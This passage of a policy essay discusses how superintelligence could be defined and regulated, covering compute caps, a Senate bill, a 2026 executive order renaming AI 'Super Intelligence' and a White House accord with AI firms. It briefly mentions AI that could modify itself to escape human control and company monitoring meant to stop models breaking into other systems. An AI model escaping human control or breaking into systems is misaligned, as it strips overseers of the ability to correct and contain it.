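Regulators could lower the cap by two-thirds every year to compensate. After five years, they would be looking for groups of 41 chips, which fit in a small room, instead of groups of 10,000. A lasting agreement would therefore probably have to restrict research on algorithms too, which is harder for inspectors to check than the number of chips. The table may be too pessimistic, though, because researchers need large experiments to find some of the better algorithms, and the cap would prevent those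 experiments.

Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a very generally superhuman AI, so a cap on training operations can't mark where that level begins. A ban may not need to mark it, because regulators could set the cap far enough below any plausible estimate to stop both slightly and vastly superhuman systems. But a lower cap would block more of the AI that people would find useful and cause greater losses to industry and investors. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible would see no benefit to justify those losses.

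### What "superintelligence" means in public documents

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Greenblatt's highest level, and neither his "greatly" nor the statement's "significantly" specifies how large the margin must be. Because the ban covers development, someone would also have to judge whether a system would qualify before it was finished.

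The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate a month earlier, sets a lower bar for artificial superintelligence. The AI has to match or exceed people in most domains, so one that is no better than people at most work could qualify. It also has to act autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

The US government now uses the term far more loosely than either. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the old one's legal definition. That definition, in U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that pursue human-set objectives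 by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so it probably includes email spam filters.

Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) had objected a week earlier that the term already described hypothetical machines better than people at a broad range of tasks. The order has little immediate legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute, places no obligations on private companies and has no penalties.

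A new definition could matter more. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one for Congress, though it doesn't say whether he must publish it. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*, the White House wants the definition to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". If the definition moved with the frontier, no treaty or safety rule could use it as a fixed threshold, because the best system of 2026 might count as superintelligent at first and no longer count a few years later, without having changed.

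Trump has pressed for wider use of the term "super intelligence", and in late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge.

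Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that the new federal language may diverge from international standards and state laws. If another country proposed a treaty to prohibit superintelligence, the treaty would cover all AI under the current US definition, so negotiators would first have to find another term for the systems they were worried about.

### The White House accord

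On the day he signed the order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Neither Arnold & Porter's account of the accord nor Business Standard's *US AI accord* includes a definition of superintelligence. The commitments don't depend on one, because the controls are meant for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models".

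Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and a committee of the board oversees both. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Anyone with access to a company's records could check whether it has hired an auditor or set up a committee. It is harder to establish whether the controls work, and Business Standard notes that the accord provides no common auditor or single testing method.

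The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Arnold & Porter think it could still have legal consequences. If a company broke its public promises, regulators or private parties might sue it for deceptive practices, and a listed company might also be liable for misleading investors. Customers could write the accord's controls into contracts, and courts might treat those controls as part of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed.

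These routes suit specific promises. A regulator could prove that a company had falsely claimed to have an auditor. But if a company had promised to stop short of superintelligence, the regulator would have to prove that a particular system was superintelligent, and the company could hire experts to dispute that.

### Is a vague term good enough?

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise. It accepts that such terms are "reductive" and that human and AI abilities are both uneven, but argues that the terms are still convenient because they correspond to crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society.

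An exact definition seems unnecessary for deciding what to aim for. People who want to prevent an AI from outperforming all of humanity's experts can agree to stop well short of that level without agreeing on where it begins. Many laws also use vague terms. Courts convict people of reckless driving, for example, even though no exact speed makes driving reckless.

Courts, however, judge driving after it has happened and can compare it with thousands of earlier cases. There are no earlier cases of superintelligence, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of a ban. A company that wanted to continue could always claim that its system was not superintelligent, and there would be no agreed test to show otherwise.

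Much therefore depends on who applies the word "superintelligent". Anthropic suggests in its policy that outside bodies should decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Drug regulators make a similar judgment when they decide whether a medicine is safe. "Safe" is no more exact than "superintelligent", but drug regulators can rely on trials whose results other doctors can check. A regulator of very generally superhuman AI would often have no such results and might have to count computer chips instead.
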